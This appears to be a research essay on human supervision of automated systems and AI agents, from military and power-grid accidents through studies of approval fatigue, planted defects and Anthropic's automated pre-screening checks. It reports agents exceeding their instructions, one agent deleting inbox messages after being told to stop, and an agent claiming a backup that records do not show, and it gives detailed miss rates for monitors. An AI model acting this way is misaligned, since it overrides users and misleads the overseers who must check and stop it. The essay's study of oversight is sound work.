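A test alarm every five minutes would have been a simple remedy. The operators would then have known by about 14:20 that the alarm system was broken, some 45 minutes before the first major line failed. They could have checked the lines by hand and asked neighbouring control rooms what they saw.

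The software failure does not fully explain the blackout. BTW Media points out that the grid was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05, nearly an hour after the alarms stopped, though it was weaker than the operators realised. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry's reliability council, attributes the blackout to what people and organisations did or failed to do. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines and had no reliable procedure for telling operators when their monitoring tools had failed.

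According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that the company could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. That would have meant deliberately cutting off many customers, which is hard for an operator to justify without knowing that the alternative is far worse. The hour was long enough to act, but most of it passed before anyone knew they had to decide.

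### Wrong picture, trusted machine, missing picture

| | Vincennes | Patriot | FirstEnergy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to act | Under 4 minutes | About a minute for the Tornado | An hour after the first major line failed |
| What people believed | A fighter was diving towards the ship | The system had found a missile | The grid was strained but stable |
| What the machine had | The correct altitude | A false classification | Readings, but no working alarms |
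| What might have helped | A visible altitude trend | Practice with false alarms and a clear display of the firing mode | A warning that the alarms had failed |

A remedy for one of these failures could make another worse. Fogarty's opinion implies that the captain of the Vincennes should have relied more on the machine, while the Patriot crews needed to rely on theirs less. Advice to "trust the automation" or "trust your judgement" is too general to help much. Crews need to know which outputs are direct measurements, such as altitude, and which are the system's interpretations, such as the label "missile".

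Time pressure also affected each case differently. It left the Vincennes's officers little opportunity to check a report that one glance could have corrected. Even with another minute, a Patriot crew would still have needed a way to test the classification. In Ohio, the operators felt too little pressure because the equipment that should have alerted them to the urgency gave no warning.

### Hindsight

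An investigator with the Vincennes's tapes can follow one aircraft and ignore everything else, but the crew were also fighting gunboats, in a ship that turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell from the consoles. A timeline leaves out the many warnings that turned out not to matter, which makes the right decision look easier than it was.

Hawley sees the same distortion in the Army's response to the F-18 shooting. A board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer who ordered the launchers to ready, concluding that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crew had done what the Army trained them to do and probably did not know they had fired at an aircraft.

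Hawley's claim that the shootings were "waiting to happen" deserves the same caution, but he set out the risks in a 1992 paper, eleven years before the shootings, which is much better evidence than a warning remembered afterwards. Even so, Hawley says specialists can predict the kinds of error a system will produce far better than how many will occur or when.

Witnesses' memories can change after the event too. Several of the Vincennes's crew remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired. The tapes show the plane passed that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea. A fairer way to judge a crew would be to give other crews the same information at the same speed, without telling them the outcome, and see how many make the same decision.

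### Why accidents give misleading rates

Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the Iraq war of 2003, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, so a pilot's risk of being shot down by Patriot on any one mission was about 1 in 20,500. But Patriot engaged only eleven targets, so two of its decisions to fire, or 18%, were wrong.

The second figure depends heavily on how many real missiles there are. Suppose another war had 4,100 friendly missions and 100 enemy missiles, and Patriot made mistakes at the same rate per mission. It would shoot down 0.2 friendly aircraft on average while engaging 100 missiles, so about 0.2% of its engagements would be mistakes. Whether the automatic mode is reasonable or reckless could therefore depend on how many missiles the enemy fires.

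The Vincennes's captain faced a similar problem. How likely an aircraft seemed to be an airliner depended on whether he had in mind all the traffic over the Gulf or only the aircraft that American ships had challenged. More than 1,700 commercial flights passed through one nearby air traffic control centre in a single week, so an aircraft over the Gulf was quite likely to be an airliner. But of the 150 challenges that American ships in the region issued in the month before the shooting, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to commercial aircraft.

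These figures don't measure how often supervisors prevent disasters. If a Patriot operator rejects a false alarm, or a grid operator notices that the alarms have stopped, there may be no accident to investigate. To estimate how often people catch such errors, researchers would need records of near misses and ordinary shifts, or simulator tests with a known number of errors.

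## How well do people supervise AI systems as they work?

Researchers can plant errors in an AI agent's work without endangering anyone, and the software records how the user responds. Studies of agents can therefore include a known number of errors, which accident reports lack. Most of these studies concern software development, where agents write code, run commands and change files for a person.

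### Reviewing instead of watching

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Nearly all used agents several times a week, but they rarely watched an agent while it worked. They set limits and agreed on a plan with the agent beforehand, and did most of their checking afterwards by reading the changes and running tests. They usually gave agents small tasks, so there was little to watch.

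To save time, the developers used four shortcuts when reviewing the results. They took the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. The last shortcut is the riskiest, because people use it when they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

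Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers, and all were early or heavy users. The interviews show that these habits exist but not how common they are. Agents have also taken on much longer tasks since 2025, and a quick look at the end may be a poorer check on several hours of work than on a short task.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 interviews with a larger survey. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions and oversight, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 52% said they checked the result at the end. The first figure seems to conflict with the earlier interviews, but people can step in when something looks wrong even if they aren't watching most of the time. Both studies rely on what people say they do.

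#### Finishing before understanding

For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The users said that under time pressure they put finishing a task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some skipped checks on purpose, while others realised only later that they had skipped them. These are recollections, and the experiment that followed did not vary how much time people had.

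In the experiment, 36 people who knew some Python used an agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the required tests in two others. In the last two, it passed those tests but contained a silent defect. In one of these, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Anyone who tried a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen that the total was not zero.

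Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The table shows where the others got stuck.

| How far participants got | Silent defects, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Made any check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Got a result that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

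They fixed the other two without such a targeted check. Many participants reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. The largest drop was between participants who checked anything and those who checked something relevant, so a reminder to check the work might achieve little.

They also usually didn't realize when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although part of that difference is the time spent on the repair.

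Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, after which the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for some of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This result is tentative because the second group had only six people, but it fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency.

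### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as these requests repeat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the requests. By August 2026 they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

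People may approve nearly every request and still be paying attention. If 97% of the requests are reasonable, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed but only 3% of its individual requests, and this difference is more informative than the approval rate alone. People may find a plan easier to judge than a command, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

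Anthropic then tested attention directly with 1,053 paid testers working on programming tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Testers might take more care with their own projects, where they have something to lose. Those who approved everything quickly may also have reached 50 requests sooner, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. And the company was comparing people with an automated check that it was about to make the default. Still, the 17% is perhaps the most revealing figure. Most testers missed the danger before they had seen many requests, so fatigue can't be the only problem.

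A request for approval may also not tell people what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. It attributes 80 of these to users who had turned on automatic approval and 31 to uninformative requests, with some overlap. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

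Some people avoid approval requests altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time. One developer they interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

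#### Would fewer requests help?

If fatigue were the main problem, people would judge requests better when they got fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three ways of granting permission with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each person supervised 18 actions by a simulated agent that handled everyday tasks such as email and purchases, and seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

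One group approved or refused every action, and a second had an AI model review the actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
| --- | --- |
| The user, one action at a time | about 40% |
| An AI model reviewed each action | about 46% |
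| The user's own rules | about 60% |

The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but more of the unrequested actions went ahead. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since people may have welcomed the extra help. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that people use the attention they save on one request to examine the next.

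#### Ninety seconds per request

Suppose a company has 40 agents that each make three requests an hour, and three people to supervise them. The supervisors receive 120 requests an hour, or 40 each, which leaves 90 seconds per request if they do nothing else. Requests that arrive together would have to wait, so the supervisors need some slack. To be busy no more than 70% of the time, the limit Cummings and Mitchell cited for drone operators, they can spend at most 63 seconds on each request.

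That may be enough time to decide whether to delete a folder, but it is far too little to find a silent defect of the kind that took programmers over ten minutes. At this pace, each supervisor would reach their fiftieth request after 75 minutes. If they then behaved like Anthropic's testers, they would stop about one dangerous command in 20 for the rest of the shift. The company would do better to reduce the number of requests and spend the time it saves reviewing finished work.

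### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents weaken the abilities their users need to supervise them. An agent produces more text than its user can read, and the user also has their own work to do. The user falls back on quick judgements and gets less practice at the task. This makes the agent's mistakes harder to spot, so the user approves more of them. If developers then train agents on these approvals, the agents may get better at producing work that looks acceptable to a tired person.

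There is good evidence that people over-rely on automation, and the developers' shortcuts show that similar habits occur with agents. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies in which people who used AI thought less critically, and users' own accounts of struggling to concentrate. But much of this evidence comes from people who used AI to write, learn or make decisions. The claim that months of supervising agents would have the same effect is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop a potential one.

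The programming experiment offers some evidence that skill doesn't inevitably decline. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between people's experience with agents and the number of defects they fixed, and participants did better once they had seen their results. However, a single session with 36 people can't rule out a slow loss of skill. To detect one, researchers would have to test the same supervisors repeatedly over months and compare them with people who kept doing the work by hand.

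Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that people using a search engine evaluate pages, while people using an agent have to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. That is a good reason to expect supervising an agent to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

Their remedies would be useful even if the strongest version of their argument is wrong. They suggest that people record their own view before they see the agent's, review related actions together, and regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also suggest planting known errors, as airports do, to see whether supervisors catch them. This would give supervisors the feedback that seemed to help the programmers. They acknowledge that measuring people's attention is also a form of workplace surveillance.

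### Letting software check first

Automated pre-screening reduces the number of requests by using software to select which actions need a closer look. Anthropic's version doesn't check when an agent reads files or edits those in the current project, because the user can usually reverse the edits. A separate AI model examines riskier actions. It receives the user's instructions and the proposed action but not the agent's explanation, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision.

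The check has a fast first step that flags anything suspicious, including 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second step that rechecks the flagged actions. Together, the two steps block 0.4% of harmless actions and miss 17% of the actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions, though the 17% figure comes from only 52 cases.

The check could help a human reviewer by raising the share of reviewed actions that are dangerous. Suppose agents attempt 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A person who reviewed them all would find one dangerous action in every thousand. At the rates above, the check would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If it sent those 48 to a person, about one in six would be dangerous.

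The actual system sends people far fewer cases. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. The system calls in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user therefore gets the cases the software could not resolve, much as Bainbridge described, but doesn't see the dangerous actions the software wrongly allowed.

Anthropic's test with paid testers suggests that many people would have missed those too. The company ran its check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands.

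| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The software check stopped 937 commands, and adding the testers would have raised this to 943. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the software's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, rather than 6. People and software seem to have found some of the same commands hard to recognise as dangerous, which limits how much a second check can add.

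Users have one advantage over the software, because they know what they meant by their instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in its earlier test, the software detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. A user who asked an agent to "clean up" some files can say at once whether that included deleting the only copy. Pre-screening might work better if the software prompted users to clarify unclear permission instead of treating a vague instruction as consent.

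Sessions from actual use showed the same pattern as the test. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, and may have chosen differently for risky work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

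Software can also monitor what happens inside a model, but Anthropic's interpretability team said in December 2026 that its tools for this were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A supervisor who sees only what such tools select could mistake a lack of alerts for a sign that nothing is wrong, as FirstEnergy's operators did.

### Stopping an agent

When a check fails, someone has to stop the agent. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure excludes the time a person needs to notice the problem and decide to give the order. If an agent will do serious damage in five minutes, and a supervisor takes three minutes to notice the problem and another 90 seconds to understand it and decide, 30 seconds remain and the halt comes up to five seconds too late.

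Telling an agent to stop is less reliable than using a control that cuts it off. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and continued when told to stop. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that correcting an agent mid-task was unreliable. One preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

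Stopping an agent can leave a task half done. For example, an agent moving customer records between two databases might have deleted some from the first before copying them to the second. Designers can prevent such losses by having the agent copy and verify each record before it deletes the original.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and policing. An ordinary programming agent usually falls outside this category. Under Article 14, the overseers of a high-risk system must be able to:

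- understand its capabilities and limits, and detect problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Requiring a safe state is sensible, as the half-moved database shows. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, since Skitka's training on the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

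When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because people can check much less carefully when they see a colleague's answer first. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

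The Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone who has to comply will need to check the dates in the current text.

### How agents differ from a control room

Most of the older evidence comes from workplaces where people know what normal operation looks like. Supervising AI agents differs from supervision in those workplaces, mostly in ways that make it harder.

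| | Control room | Supervising agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What normal looks like | Known ranges, such as a frequency close to 50 hertz | Text and code, often with no single right answer |
| Speed | Many faults develop over minutes or hours | An agent can delete files faster than a person can read the command |
| People | Trained crews with assigned duties | Often ordinary users who are also doing their own work |

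Agents also have two advantages. An agent usually does no harm while it waits for approval, whereas an overloaded power line keeps heating up. People can also often undo an agent's work by restoring an earlier version, but they can't undo a collision or an explosion. A company can make more use of both advantages by having agents work on copies and ask for approval only before changing the original.

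In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a more organised framework for oversight with three layers: people who intervene as the system works, people who look for patterns and improve the system, and people who check that it follows the rules. They apply it to air traffic control, where AI can predict aircraft paths and recommend ways to avoid collisions.

In the first layer of oversight, controllers compare the system's predictions with radar and other information, while supervisors watch the workload across several areas of airspace. Both can override a recommendation or turn off a malfunctioning system. In the second layer, engineers study logs of the recommendations that controllers rejected. Many organisations also have a basic backup system that lets every aircraft land safely if the main one becomes unusable.

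A person who uses an agent at home usually has to do all of this alone. A company could divide the work, but Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can fail if controllers and supervisors are unsure who is responsible for what. They describe an example arrangement but don't test whether it prevents accidents.

The studies of agents support some of the older findings better than others.

| Earlier finding | Does it apply to supervising agents? |
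| --- | --- |
| People check automation less when it usually works | Very probably, since the results with silent defects and dangerous commands fit |
| Requests that arrive together cause long waits | Yes, wherever agents share a few supervisors |
| People judge advice better if they form their own view first | Plausible for short tasks, but impractical if forming a view takes as long as doing the work |
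| Two people catch more if they check separately | Plausible, but these studies tested people working alone |
| People can lose skills that automation takes over | Uncertain, since the evidence from doctors is mixed and nobody in these studies was followed for months |
| A shared display can help or distract a team | Untested in these studies |

The effect of time pressure is also an open question. Experiments with time limits have studied automated advice on single decisions, such as whether an X-ray shows a weapon. An agent's work consists of many linked steps, and a hurried supervisor might miss more of its errors or let it do more.

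### A proposed display for a team

A team that supervises many agents could use a shared display. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science what would help them oversee AI. The experts first had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI system had graded, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, more insight into how the AI made its decisions, a way to contribute meaningfully, and contact with others doing the same job.

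This proposed design is based on these wishes and the earlier evidence about displays. It would show only actions that are hard to undo, because the few requests that matter would be hard to spot in a list of all 120 an hour.

| Pending action | Time left | Who has it | What the agent reports | What the records show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete an old customer database | No deadline | First supervisor | A backup exists | No backup found |
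| Email 3,000 customers about a refund | 12 minutes | Nobody yet | All are owed money | 2,940 are owed money |
| Pay a supplier's invoice | 50 minutes | Second supervisor | The amount is correct | The amount matches the order |

"Time left" is how long the team has before waiting begins to cause harm. If that time runs out, the action should not go ahead unless someone has decided in advance that acting late would be worse than acting wrongly. Showing who is handling each action should reduce duplicated work, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

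The last two columns separate the agent's account from independent evidence. On the Vincennes, the label "F-14" appeared on the large screen with no sign of how weak the evidence was. On this display, a supervisor could see at once that the agent's statement about the backup is unsupported, and open the records to check. The display should also show when the pre-screening software last passed a test, so that nobody mistakes a software failure for an hour without problems.

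A trial would need to plant dangerous actions among ordinary ones and count how many the team stopped, how many harmless ones it blocked and how long each decision took. It should also separate the effect of the layout from the effect of extra information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers a model for this. Two of its four groups of 20 reviewers saw the same facts about an agent's actions, but one group saw them in chronological order and the other saw them linked by their combined consequences.
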